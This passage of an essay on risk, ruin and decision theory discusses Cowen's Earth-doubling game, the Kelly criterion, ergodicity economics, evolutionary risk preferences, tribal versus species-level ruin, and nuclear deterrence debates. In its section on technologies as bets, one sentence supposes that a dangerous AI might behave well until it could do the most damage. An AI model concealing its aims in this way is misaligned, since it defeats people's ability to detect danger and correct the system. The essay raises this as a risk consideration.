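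In other interviews, Bankman-Fried had defended risk neutrality by arguing that problems such as tropical diseases cost so much to solve that a donor's second billion dollars does as much good as the first. Constantin objects in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that a sensible donor pays for the best projects first, so each further billion does less good. This is convincing about donations, but it doesn't settle Cowen's game, because a total utilitarian thinks a second Earth full of equally good lives is worth as much as the first.

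Someone who rejects the game therefore has to reject part of that view. They might value human history for its achievements, as Parfit and Coghlan do, and think that a copy adds less than the loss of the only Earth would take away. Or they might apply a concave utility function to welfare itself. If utility is the square root of the number of Earths, playing one round is worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, and refusing is worth 1. Constantin objects to letting vanishingly improbable outcomes dominate a decision. That objection has more force against playing 20 rounds than against playing one, since the chance of winning a single round is 51%.

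### Defenses of probable failure

In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith defends choosing options that will probably fail. He compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 and gives three arguments for taking the chance.

One argument breaks the small probability into larger ones. Suppose you are indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a coin flip that saves either twice as many or nobody. If you string seven of these flips together, you should be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is clearly better than that, so you should also prefer it to saving one person for certain.

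Carlsmith also imagines drawing one ball from an urn of 100, where one particular ball saves all 1,000 people. It doesn't matter to any of them which ball saves them, since each is equally likely to be drawn. So we can reassign ten people to each ball without making the gamble any better or worse, and it then saves ten people whichever ball is drawn. Finally, if the rescuer would otherwise save one person at random, each of the 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of living without the gamble and a 1% chance with it, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble.

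These arguments are persuasive for rescues, but two of them don't apply to Cowen's game. The argument from what everyone wants counts against playing. Everyone now alive survives if nobody plays and has only a 51% chance of surviving if somebody does, while the people who gain are those who would otherwise never exist. The urn argument assumes that the value of saving one person doesn't depend on who else survives. People who find extinction uniquely bad deny this, because the last survivors are the only ones who can have descendants.

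The argument from coin flips carries over and supports playing on. But if utility has no upper limit, the same reasoning leads to fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of some sufficiently great good is better than any sure good. Carlsmith calls this a red flag, and it is one reason he is interested in utility functions with an upper limit.

Another defense of playing is that people underestimate the prize. On this view, doubling the value of the world means adding something as valuable as everyone alive and their whole possible future, which is far more than doubling the population. If the prize were a world without aging or serious suffering, many people might at least consider a single flip. After a few wins, however, a sensible player would stop, because the world would be so good that no available prize could double its value again.

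That is a plausible defense of the first round or two, but if the world can become too good to double, value has an upper limit. The game was so troubling because value seemed to have no such limit. In Cowen's version the prize is another Earth, and a total utilitarian has no reason to think the thousandth Earth is worth less than the second.

### How much to stake

A gambler can avoid Cowen's problem by staking only part of what they have. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how large a part is best for someone who bets repeatedly at favorable odds. Let p now be the chance of winning an even-money bet, and let f be the fraction of their wealth that the gambler stakes each time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series of n bets they will win about pn times, so their wealth grows by a factor of about

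(1 + f)^(pn) × (1 − f)^((1 − p)n).

The logarithm of this factor, divided by n, is the growth rate per bet:

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero, which requires

p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f),

and therefore

f = 2p − 1.

This is the Kelly criterion for even-money bets. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of their wealth, and with a 51% chance, only 2%. They should stake everything only if they are certain to win. The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with $1 and makes 100 bets with a 60% chance of winning each.

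| Fraction staked each time | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 | $1 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $7.50 | $50 |
| 40% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| Everything | $0 | $83 million |

A gambler who stakes 40% of their money on each bet ends up poorer after a typical run of luck, even though every bet is favorable. Staking everything each time gives by far the highest expected wealth but makes ruin almost certain. At Cowen's odds of 51%, even a gambler who stakes the ideal 2% typically needs about 3,500 bets to double their money.

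### Technologies as bets

In a 2023 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander applied this rule to civilization. He was responding to a comparison between people who want to slow down AI and the activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He agreed that the activists had done great harm by making the world more dependent on fossil fuels, but he thought the comparison left out how much each technology puts at stake.

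Alexander's example is a gambler who can guess a coin flip correctly 75% of the time. By Kelly's formula, the gambler should stake 2 × 0.75 − 1, or half, of their money on each flip, as he recommends. He is also right that someone who stakes everything each time has about a 76% chance of being broke after five flips. He says that a gambler who starts with $1,000 and stakes $1 each time can expect to have $1,008 after five flips. The correct figure is $1,002.50, but this small mistake doesn't affect the argument. A gambler who stakes half each time will most likely win four of the five flips and finish with about $2,531.

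Alexander considers science and technology very good bets. Some technologies went badly, including leaded gasoline and thalidomide, but these were setbacks in the sense used here, because society mostly recovered and could go on betting. Developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, they may suffer some accidents but will probably end up much better off. If they try ten that could each kill everyone, at the same odds, humanity's chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

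The figure depends on those odds, as several of his readers pointed out. If each technology had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, humanity would have a 99.999% chance of surviving all ten. Alexander's opponents could accept everything he writes about betting and still disagree with him about the probability.

Some readers objected that a field of research isn't a single bet, because people can do some of the work and continue only if the results are good. This approach is good when early failures are small and easy to notice. Alexander worries that a dangerous AI might behave well until it could do the most damage. If so, a series of small successes would be weak evidence that the next step was safe.

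Another reader thought Alexander had it backwards, because people can pursue a technology to a greater or lesser extent, but refusing it altogether stakes everything on the belief that it is too dangerous. Refusal can certainly do harm, especially if the technology would have reduced other risks. But a society that refuses a technology this year can usually change its mind later, which is impossible after extinction. A more serious difficulty is that, unlike a gambler who walks out of a casino, a country that stops its own research may still be exposed to the risks that other countries take.

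### Whether Kelly's rule depends on logarithmic utility

The growth rate g(f) is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth, so maximizing it is the same as maximizing expected utility for someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function. Economists dispute whether this equivalence is a coincidence or the only good reason to follow the rule.

According to *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters 2011), Kelly considered utility unnecessary and "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was studying. Constantin agrees with Kelly. She says the logarithm appears because repeated bets multiply wealth, and that someone who cares only about their long-run total should follow the rule even if they aren't averse to risk.

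But "long-run total" can mean either the typical result or the average. Staking 20% on the 60% coin gives the best typical result, while staking everything gives the best average. Constantin acknowledges this, and argues for ignoring outcomes whose probability shrinks toward zero. For any finite number of bets, though, those outcomes still have some probability, so a gambler who cares about the average has a reason to count them.

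Demski argues in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that concentrating on typical results is a poor principle in general. His example is a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and takes it on tails. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes half their money on each of 100 flips ends with $100 if they get 50 heads, $400 if they get 51 and $25 if they get 49. The last two outcomes are each nearly as likely as an even split, and they average $212.50, a gain that planning only for the typical case misses.

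Planning for the typical case can also be reckless. Someone who cares only about the median outcome, the middle one when all possibilities are ranked from worst to best and weighted by probability, ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. They would accept one round of Cowen's game, because the median outcome is two Earths, but refuse a plan to play two, because the chance of surviving both is only 26%. The reasoning that makes Kelly's rule look prudent over many bets therefore doesn't rule out staking the whole world on a single bet.

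Choosing the plan that does best at a lower point in the ranking, such as the 2% mark, avoids this result but creates another problem. Demski points out that if every option has at least a 10% chance of the worst possible failure, they are all equally bad at the 2% mark. A group with a high background risk of ruin would then have no basis for choosing between its options.

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Paul Samuelson (2011) accepts that someone who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up richer than he will after enough bets, but replies that he is acting on his own tastes for risk. Finishing ahead nearly every time doesn't make up for a rare disaster, or for missing a rare fortune, if the disaster or fortune is big enough. Ross (1999) says that insisting on the fastest growth amounts to calling every other utility function irrational.

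With the coin that wins 60% of the time, someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth should stake about 38% of their current wealth on every bet. Someone more cautious, whose utility is −1 divided by their wealth, should stake about 10%. Neither figure moves toward Kelly's 20% as the number of bets increases.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) explains why a long future doesn't make these differences disappear. It studies someone who must choose a policy in advance for a long series of good and bad periods, with examples including an investor's wealth and a population that could die out. (Larry Samuelson is not the economist Paul Samuelson.) The proportion of good periods will almost certainly be close to its expected value, but for most utility functions, expected utility depends mainly on one or two unlikely proportions at which the results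 are extremely good or extremely bad.

In the coin example, the person with square-root utility bets as a Kelly gambler would if the coin won 69% of the time. The more cautious person bets as if it won 55% of the time. Both know the true figure is 60%, but the first is planning for an unlikely run of good luck and the second for an unlikely run of bad luck. Eden and colleagues don't take a position on whether people should let such unlikely events guide them. But their result undermines the hope that someone facing enough gambles can ignore attitudes to risk and plan for the usual case.

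Demski tried to defend Kelly's rule by showing that the prospect of many future bets would make almost any utility function behave like a logarithm. Future bets can change how someone values money now. For example, a person who has $2.50 and needs $5 for a bus gains a great deal from the chance to make an even double-or-nothing bet. But the economist Jan Mossin had shown that utility functions such as the square root keep their shape however many investments lie ahead. One argument for Kelly's rule that Demski's criticism doesn't refute is that no other strategy beats it more than half the time. That may matter to an investor who wants to be richer than the neighbors, but humanity as a whole isn't trying to outdo a rival.

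Demski still considers Kelly's rule a decent rule of thumb for money, because independent evidence suggests that money has roughly logarithmic utility for people. That evidence doesn't cover lives or years of welfare.

### Averages over time

In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, the physicist Ole Peters defends Kelly's conclusion more radically. He starts from the physicists' concept of an ergodic quantity, one whose average over time equals its expected value. Wealth often isn't ergodic. Suppose a gambler's wealth rises by 50% when a coin lands heads and falls by 40% when it lands tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so over time the gambler loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is over 130 times the starting amount, but a gambler who gets 50 heads has about 0.5% of that starting amount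 left.

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) propose that people should judge gambles by how fast their wealth will grow over time. This leads to the same choices as logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiply wealth, and the same choices as maximizing expected money when they are added to it. In this theory, known as ergodicity economics, the logarithm comes from how wealth changes, not from anyone's psychology. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) extend the criticism of expected value to expected utility, which they consider often irrelevant because no individual will experience it.

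This idea has obvious appeal in Cowen's game. The 1.22 Earths a player can expect after ten rounds are an average over possible worlds, nearly all of which are empty. We live in only one of these worlds and can't share in the winnings of the others.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility is a way of ranking options before anyone knows what will happen, and was never supposed to be something a person receives. People can use it even for a choice they will make only once. Any decision under uncertainty involves considering outcomes that may never happen, and doing so doesn't require parallel universes.

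Doctor and colleagues also construct a case in which faster average growth seems to be the wrong goal. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Under the first process, each round divides their wealth by 1,000, so they are certain to end with a tiny fraction of a cent. Under the second, each round multiplies their wealth by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is divided by a number with 200,001 digits. There is a more than 99.9% chance that the second process leaves them with $10 million. The rare loss is so extreme that the first process has the higher average growth rate, but almost everyone would choose the second.

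The example works because there are only three rounds. If the second process ran for 10,000 rounds, the person would have about a 63% chance of suffering the loss, which no number of tenfold gains in that time could make up for. Average growth is a good guide to what will probably happen over a long enough period, but the person choosing may not have that long. The example is also a problem for logarithmic utility, which ranks the two processes the same way average growth does.

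Peters (2020) responded in *Nature Physics*. The economists Matthew Ford and John Kay later argued that ergodicity economics avoids the hard problem of decisions under uncertainty by considering only cases in which no measurable uncertainty is left. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters (2023), answer that this misunderstands their theory. They accept that the criticism would be justified if Ford and Kay had described the theory correctly.

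Demski raises another difficulty, which may matter more for ruin. To calculate an average over time, one must choose which quantity to average and how to treat the present choice as a game that people could repeat indefinitely. This is natural for an investor who reinvests every year, but much less so for a choice that could end the series. A species facing a single, unprecedented gamble has no obvious series to average over. Peters and his colleagues are right that an average over possible worlds can be a misleading forecast for one world, but a forecast doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking.

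### A stake that cannot be divided

Logarithmic utility is hard to apply to ruin, even for someone who accepts it. The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so having nothing has a utility of minus infinity. Any gamble with even a tiny chance of total ruin therefore also has an expected utility of minus infinity, however large the prize.

Alexander doesn't go this far. He allows that the first vaccination had a minute chance of creating a pathogen that would kill everyone, but he doesn't think people should have refused it for that reason. He also finds the idea of never building AI depressing. He advises treating bets that stake everything differently from other bets, but not rejecting all of them, and he can't use Kelly's formula to decide which ones to accept.

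If background risk gives every option some chance of ruin, then every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the rule can't rank a 1% risk of ruin above a 99% risk. Treating ruin as infinitely bad creates the same problem.

One solution is to give ruin a low but finite utility. Suppose utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of Earths. Ruin then has a utility of zero, and someone with one Earth should stake it on a second if the chance of winning is above 63%. Someone with 1,024 Earths should stake them all to double the number only if the chance is above about 91%. This pattern of caution is reasonable, but it depends on a choice about how bad ruin is, which can't be derived from the mathematics of repeated bets.

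Kelly's rule also assumes that the gambler can decide how much to stake. In Cowen's game, the stake under the formula would be 2% of the total, but the player must stake everything or nothing. A civilization with 50 Earths could follow the formula by staking one. Humanity has one Earth, so it can limit its stake only when a danger threatens some groups of people and spares the rest.

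## When the group at risk is a tribe and when it is the species

A danger that strikes only some groups of people can ruin a tribe but be merely a setback for the species. "Tribe" here means any group whose ruin the rest of humanity would survive, such as a band, a people or a state. A gamble that would be reckless for a tribe can therefore still be sensible for the species.

### Taleb's ordering of levels

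In "The Logic of Risk Taking", a chapter of his 2018 book *Skin in the Game*, Taleb ranks groups by how bad their ruin would be. Manifold (2018), in *Po nan Jwèt la*, a review of the book, lists the six levels, which run from the least serious ruin to the most serious:

1. You
2. Family, friends and pets
3. Tribe
4. Self-defined extended tribe
5. Humanity
6. Ecosystem

Cobb (2018), in *Ruin is forever (revisited)*, quotes Taleb's reason from a draft of the chapter: "I am renewable, not humanity or the ecosystem." Others can carry on after one person dies, but not if everyone does.

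Cobb also retells a thought experiment from the draft. If a hundred people each gamble at a casino for a day and the 28th goes bust, the 29th is unaffected. But if Taleb's imaginary cousin gambles there for a hundred days in a row and goes bust on day 28, the cousin cannot gamble on day 29. A species divided into many tribes is like the hundred gamblers, while each tribe is like the cousin.

In a review for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling quotes Taleb's view that anything that hinders survival "at an individual, collective, tribal, or general level" is irrational. Taleb also needs the ordering of the levels, because this view gives no guidance when protecting one level endangers another. For example, a soldier who dies defending a city accepts ruin at level 1 to prevent it at level 3.

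The ordering doesn't show how much worse ruin is at each level, but assigning finite stakes can. If a tribe holds 5% of humanity's stake, V, its certain ruin is as bad as a 5% risk of extinction. Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for systemic ruin, so the ruin of a single tribe would presumably fall under ordinary risk management, although it is just as irreversible for that tribe.

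Manifold disputes putting the ecosystem at the top of the list. He denies that the present ecosystem is unique or irreplaceable, since humans and their domestic animals have already replaced over 98% of the biomass of higher mammals. He would manage risks to the ecosystem only as far as this serves humanity. The disagreement is partly about whether nature is valuable for its own sake, which a ranking by renewability cannot settle.

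### One coin or many

An example shows how much the species gains from having many tribes. In every generation, each tribe has a 51% chance of splitting into two and a 49% chance of dying out. These are the odds of Cowen's game, but each tribe's outcome is independent of the others'.

Let x be the chance that the line descended from one tribe eventually dies out. The tribe may die at once, with probability 0.49. Otherwise it splits, and both branches have to die out, which has probability x². Therefore

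x = 0.49 + 0.51x².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.49/0.51, or about 0.961. The smaller one is correct because the chance that the line has died out is 0.49 after one generation, and applying the formula again for each later generation brings it closer to 0.961 but never past it.

A single line is thus about 96% likely to die out. If the species starts with n tribes and their coins are independent, the chance that every line dies out is 0.961 to the power of n. With one shared coin, all the tribes split or die together, so the species is certain to die out eventually.

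| Tribes at the start | Chance of eventual extinction, separate coins | Chance of eventual extinction, shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% |
| 10 | 67% | 100% |
| 100 | 2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 4 in 10¹⁸ | 100% |

With 100 tribes and separate coins, the species has a 98% chance of surviving, but on average only about four of the original tribes will have any descendants in the long run.

Within a single generation, a tribe has a 49% chance of dying out whether all tribes share one coin or each has its own, so members who care only about their own tribe have no reason to prefer either. For a species of 100 tribes, the chance of extinction in that generation is 49% with a shared coin and about 1 in 10³¹ with separate coins.

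If there is unlimited room, someone who wants the largest expected number of tribes has no reason to prefer separate coins either, because the expected number grows by 2% a generation in both cases. But with a shared coin, as in Cowen's game, this average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous number. If the Earth has room for only 1,000 tribes and the species starts with 100, the expected number after ten generations is about 122 with separate coins and 1.2 with a shared coin. With limited room, even tribes with separate coins will all die out eventually, though this could take an extremely long time.

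### Whether evolution made people fear shared risks

Natural selection might have made people more afraid of shared risks without anyone having thought about the species. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asked which attitude to risk would leave the most descendants. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain his result with two types of individual who each have an even chance of f₁ or f₂ offspring. Each individual of the first type flips their own coin, so in a large population the results average out and the type's numbers multiply by (f₁ + f₂)/2 every generation. Individuals of the second type share "a single giant coin", so their numbers multiply by f₁ in about half of all generations and by f₂ in the rest. In the long run they grow by a factor of √(f₁f₂) per generation, which is smaller than (f₁ +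 f₂)/2 unless f₁ and f₂ are equal.

If the coin gives each person an average of either half an offspring or two, the type with personal coins grows by 25% a generation and is about nine times as numerous after ten generations. The type with the shared coin typically doesn't grow. A third type guaranteed 1.1 offspring would outgrow the type with the shared coin but not the type with personal coins. Selection therefore favors people who accept this gamble when the coin is personal and refuse it when the coin is shared. Heller and Nehama describe the best rule as logarithmic utility for shared risks and linear utility for independent ones.

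The difference can be large. In one of Robson and Robalino's examples, a catastrophe that kills 97% of the population has a 1% chance of happening each year. This threat adds about one percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death but lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 points. To show that such catastrophes are possible, they cite a genetic study suggesting that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. If the study is right, this fall was presumably ruin for most bands then alive but a setback for the ancestral line.

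In *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, Price and Jones find that natural selection can favor giving extra weight to bad outcomes, much as Buchak's risk-weighted rule does. Jones explains in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar suggests how evolution wired us for "irrational" decisions* that one generation without offspring ends a lineage, however well earlier generations did. He expects very poor people to be especially cautious because they are closest to losing everything.

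Robson's result depends on how the model treats time. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes let births and deaths happen continuously instead of once per generation. If a shared risk only switches the population between a high growth rate and a low one, the population grows at the average of the two rates, and sharing the risk does not slow growth. Robson and Robalino answer that sharing the risk usually does slow growth when fertility or mortality depends on age, as it does in humans. Most threats of ruin resemble natural disasters, which cut the population at once and which Robatto and Szentes treat separately from changes in birth and death rates.

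### Small groups and cautious gamblers

Robson's independent gamblers can ignore risk because their population is large. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) simulated small populations. Each digital agent inherits a number c between 0 and 1 and gambles once in its life. It receives 1/c with probability c and nothing otherwise, so every strategy yields 1 on average. An agent with a c of 1 always receives 1, while one with a c of 0.1 has a 1 in 10 chance of receiving 10. Agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the population size stays fixed, and 1% of offspring mutate to a random strategy. Hintze and colleagues ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times and compared the strategies after 950 generations.

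If selection favored neither caution nor risk, the average c would be about 0.5. In a population of 100, it was 0.69. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference for caution. But when Hintze and colleagues divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128, caution evolved again, even when half of each group migrated every generation. The preference for caution faded when the gamble decided only a small part of an agent's payoff or when agents gambled many times, although in small populations it persisted with as many as ten gambles per lifetime.

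Group size matters because an agent's offspring depend on its share of the group's total payoff. If 99 agents take a safe payoff of 1 and one agent takes a 1 in 10 chance of 10, a win raises the total to 109. The gambler can expect 0.1 × 100 × 10/109, or about 0.92 offspring, which is fewer than the others can expect. In a group of 10,000, a win hardly changes the total, and the same gambler can expect 0.999 offspring.

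Hintze and colleagues connect this to estimates that humans lived in groups of about 150 for much of their history. They suggest that rare, decisive gambles, such as competition for mates, could have made people cautious. But every agent in the simulation gambles independently, and the fixed population size prevents any group from dying out. The result can help explain why individuals avoid risking everything, but it isn't evidence that people evolved to fear the ruin of their tribe.

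Other simulations show that such results depend on the model's assumptions. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, found that how a population reproduces and how many decisions are made in a lifetime can change which attitude to risk wins. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports that adding more competing strategies to a finite population favors risky choices. It also cites evidence that people take more risks when they see competitors for scarce resources, which fits poorly with Jones's prediction about the very poor.

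Robson and Robalino report laboratory experiments by Oprea and Robalino in which people were more averse to a shared risk than to an independent one, even though only the people in the session shared the risk. A dislike of inequality probably doesn't explain this, since a shared risk gives everyone the same outcome.

Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggested that Robson's theory might explain why people worry more about war, plague or ecological collapse than about car accidents and heart attacks. Yet Coleman and colleagues found that the Americans they surveyed ranked extinction risk below healthcare and poverty. This may be because our ancestors shared most of their risks with a band or a region. A fear that evolved under those conditions could make people very protective of their tribe but fairly indifferent to the species.

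### Why evolution does not settle what people ought to do

Selection favors leaving descendants, whether or not those descendants or their ancestors live well. Robson found that it can favor a gamble that is worse for the individual whatever the outcome. For example, one population might share a single coin flip that gives every member either half an offspring or two, while members of another each flip their own coin for 0.45 or 1.9. An individual has more offspring with the shared coin in both the bad outcome and the good one. But the population with personal coins grows by 17.5% a generation, while the population with the shared coin typically doesn't grow. A person deciding how to live has no obvious reason to accept fewer children just to make their type more common.

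It would also be hard to justify following evolution selectively. Robson and Robalino's models can explain why people discount the future by about 5% a year, and at that rate an endless future at today's level is worth only as much as 20 undiscounted years. Anyone who trusts an evolved fear of shared risks but rejects evolved impatience needs a reason other than evolution for treating them differently. People who value humanity's survival already have a reason to fear shared risks that doesn't depend on where the fear came from.

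### Tribes that are not interchangeable

Counting tribes as interchangeable lines of descent leaves out most of what their members care about. When a people dies out, its language, customs and memories disappear too, and they don't come back when another tribe splits in two. Someone whose own people have a 96% chance of disappearing would take little comfort from the example's 98% chance that humanity survives.

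This is a good objection to treating a tribe's ruin as a minor loss. But shared risks are still worse than separate ones, because extinction destroys every culture at once, along with anyone who might have remembered them.

Another objection is that tribes are rarely independent. Taleb and colleagues argue that human-made connections can spread the effects of a local policy around the world, whereas nature's random experiments had only local effects. Trade is the hardest connection to assess because it also helps tribes recover from local disasters.

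In the example of the 100 tribes with separate coins, each tribe has about a 4% chance of having descendants after 100 generations, and the species has a 99% chance of surviving that long. In a variant where the tribes trade, help from neighbors cuts each tribe's own chance of dying out from 49% to 40% a generation. But trade also spreads disease, and in every generation there is a 1% chance that an epidemic kills everyone.

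| After 100 generations | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given tribe has descendants | 4% | 12% |
| Chance that the species survives | 99% | 37% |

Trade triples each tribe's chances of survival but makes the species' extinction more likely than not. Over more than about 200 generations, even a tribe that cares only about itself does worse by trading. Adding tribes doesn't help, because the epidemic kills them all. The example shows that a change can make every tribe safer for a long time while making the species less safe. It isn't an argument against trade, because a real epidemic would probably leave survivors and wealth from trade could pay for medicine.

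Shared risks also make it less clear what counts as a tribe. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, show that individuals whose reproductive risks are closely correlated will appear to form groups, even if they act independently. Similarly, two states with different languages and laws may be a single group when the risk is an epidemic.

Differences in how tribes live can protect the species. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* explains that when a shock affects a whole population in the same way, some members survive only if they don't all behave alike. For example, if a flood kills everyone in a valley in 10% of generations, and a drought kills everyone on a plateau in another 30%, each tribe is safer in the valley. But if the last tribe on the plateau moves there too, the species will die out in the next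 flood, on average after ten generations. If some tribes stay on the plateau, they can resettle the valley after a flood.

### A weapon that protects one tribe

The tribes in the valley endanger the species by accident, but a tribe may also do so knowingly because it fears its own ruin. Suppose a tribe holds 5% of humanity's stake and can build a weapon that cuts its own chance of ruin by ten percentage points but raises the chance that everyone dies, including the tribe, by one point.

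| Effect of the weapon | Expected change, as a share of V |
|---|---|
| The tribe is less likely to be ruined alone | +0.50% |
| The tribe is more likely to die with everyone else | −0.05% |
| The rest of humanity is more likely to die | −0.95% |
| Total for humanity | −0.50% |

The tribe gains 0.45% of V and humanity as a whole loses 0.5%. More generally, let s be the tribe's share of V, a the cut in its own risk, and e the risk that the weapon adds for everyone. The tribe gains whenever a is greater than e, but humanity gains only if

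s × a > e.

A tribe that holds 5% of the stake would therefore have to cut its own risk by more than 20 times the risk it adds for everyone. In this example, building the weapon still seems worthwhile even to members who care about outsiders, as long as they give an outsider's welfare less than about 47% of the weight they give their own.

The figures also depend on the assumption that humanity loses 5% of V if the tribe dies out. If other people would resettle its territory and live just as well there, the loss to humanity is much smaller, and so is the benefit of protecting the tribe. Humanity's net loss from the weapon then approaches 1% of V. Members who consider their tribe irreplaceable will reject this adjustment, and they may think 5% was already too low.

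### Surrender or nuclear war

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated a real version of this choice in the American magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell wanted both sides to agree on nuclear disarmament. But if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable agreement, he thought the West should disarm alone, even if this led to communist rule over the whole world. Hook wanted the West to keep its weapons and be willing to fight rather than surrender.

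Russell's case depends on tyranny being only a setback, since it may soften or collapse and later generations can recover their freedom. A nuclear war might also kill people in neutral countries and prevent the births of people who had no part in the quarrel. In the 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell had favored threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of them. That position need not contradict his later one, because a war at that time, however terrible, would probably have been only a setback for the species.

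Hook's best argument is that Russell compares the wrong options. If one side announces that it would rather surrender than fight, the other has every reason to make demands. A side that is clearly willing to fight may never have to. So the choice is between a high chance of tyranny and a much smaller chance of war. Hook also denied that survival is the highest value. He argued that someone who would do anything to stay alive would betray any person or cause.

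An example shows where they disagree. Let the stake, V, be 10,000 years of welfare, and suppose that surrender would certainly lead to a tyranny that halves everyone's welfare for a century and then falls. The loss from surrender would equal 50 years of welfare. If we ignore wars that humanity would survive, keeping the weapons is better only if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Now suppose the tyranny has a 5% chance of becoming permanent and destroying 90% of V. The expected loss from surrender rises to about 500 years, and the acceptable increase in extinction risk rises to about 5 percentage points.

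A local utilitarian counts only the people now alive, who can expect 40 more years and would lose 20 of them under the temporary tyranny. On this view, they should accept up to a 50% chance that everyone dies to avoid the tyranny. Caring about future people strongly supports Russell if the tyranny would be temporary, but can support Hook if it would probably be permanent.

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war. Russell's defenders can point out that the regime fell, and Hook's can point out that an armed West avoided both disasters. Neither point is decisive, because a worldwide tyranny would have no free rivals and might last much longer, and the world could have survived the Cold War even if the risk was large. Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for choosing between disasters when, as here, nobody can estimate the probabilities well.

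Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who published a book on the atomic bomb in 1958, refused to treat survival as the overriding aim. He thought totalitarian rule, which could destroy the freedom that makes life worth living, was a danger comparable to nuclear war, which could destroy human life. He thought people might be justified in risking humanity's existence to resist total domination, but he didn't think a calculation could make that decision for them. He hoped a moral change in individuals and in politics would prevent the choice from arising.

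The best case for Jaspers's position starts from the common view that a person may honorably die for freedom. But when one person dies for freedom, others live to enjoy it, and no one could if everyone died. That person also chooses to die, whereas children and people in neutral countries would be killed without their consent. Jaspers could reply that people born under a permanent tyranny wouldn't have consented to that either. Still, most people who have lived under terrible dictatorships have tried to stay alive, which suggests that they found some value in their lives.

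### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer defends a strict rule against attacking civilians but allows a community to break it to save itself in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and much worse than ordinary defeat, as when a people faces massacre or enslavement.

Walzer's main example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940. Nazi Germany seemed close to victory, and Britain had hardly any way to strike back except by bombing German cities. He thinks this could justify bombing them until the danger had receded and Britain had strong allies, so he condemns later attacks such as the destruction of Dresden in 1945. Walzer considers Nazism a threat to civilization as a whole, but he also concludes, with some hesitation, that a similar threat to a single nation would be enough.

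The case for this answer is that a political community hands down a way of life from one generation to the next. Individuals can decide to die rather than do wrong, but leaders are responsible for others and may not be entitled to make that decision for a whole people. Walzer thinks leaders who order the killing, even in this emergency, still violate the victims' rights and should carry the guilt.

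Critics object that a person may not kill innocent bystanders to save their own life, and that belonging to a state doesn't obviously change this. The civilians who die belong to a community too. Leaders are also likely to exaggerate the danger, since almost any government facing defeat can call it the end of a way of life. Walzer's two conditions limit this exaggeration only if someone applies them honestly during a war.

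The bombing of German cities in Walzer's example couldn't have caused human extinction with the weapons of 1940. In the terms of the weapon example, e was zero. Someone can therefore accept his argument about 1940 but reject a nuclear attack made for the same reason.

Walzer thought that threatening to destroy cities with nuclear weapons was wrong in itself, but he reluctantly accepted it as long as there was no safer way to deter an attack. He described this as a supreme emergency that had become permanent. The exception is harder to justify for a permanent emergency than for a brief one, because the risk keeps accumulating. If deterrence adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, it adds about 9.5 percentage points over a century. A tribe that holds 5% of V couldn't justify this to the rest of humanity even if deterrence saved it from certain ruin. A defender of deterrence could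 reply that it protects many countries at once and prevents large wars that would themselves endanger the species. If so, deterrence may lower humanity's overall risk, in which case the interests of the tribe and the species no longer conflict.

### Many actors who each take a small risk

The danger grows when every tribe reasons in the same way. In one example, 20 tribes have equal stakes, and each has a 15% chance of being ruined on its own. Any tribe can build the weapon, which cuts its own chance of ruin to 5%, but each weapon adds a separate 1% chance of killing everyone. The table gives one tribe's chance of survival.

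| This tribe's choice | The other 19 refrain | The other 19 build |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 85% | 70% |
| Build | 94% | 78% |

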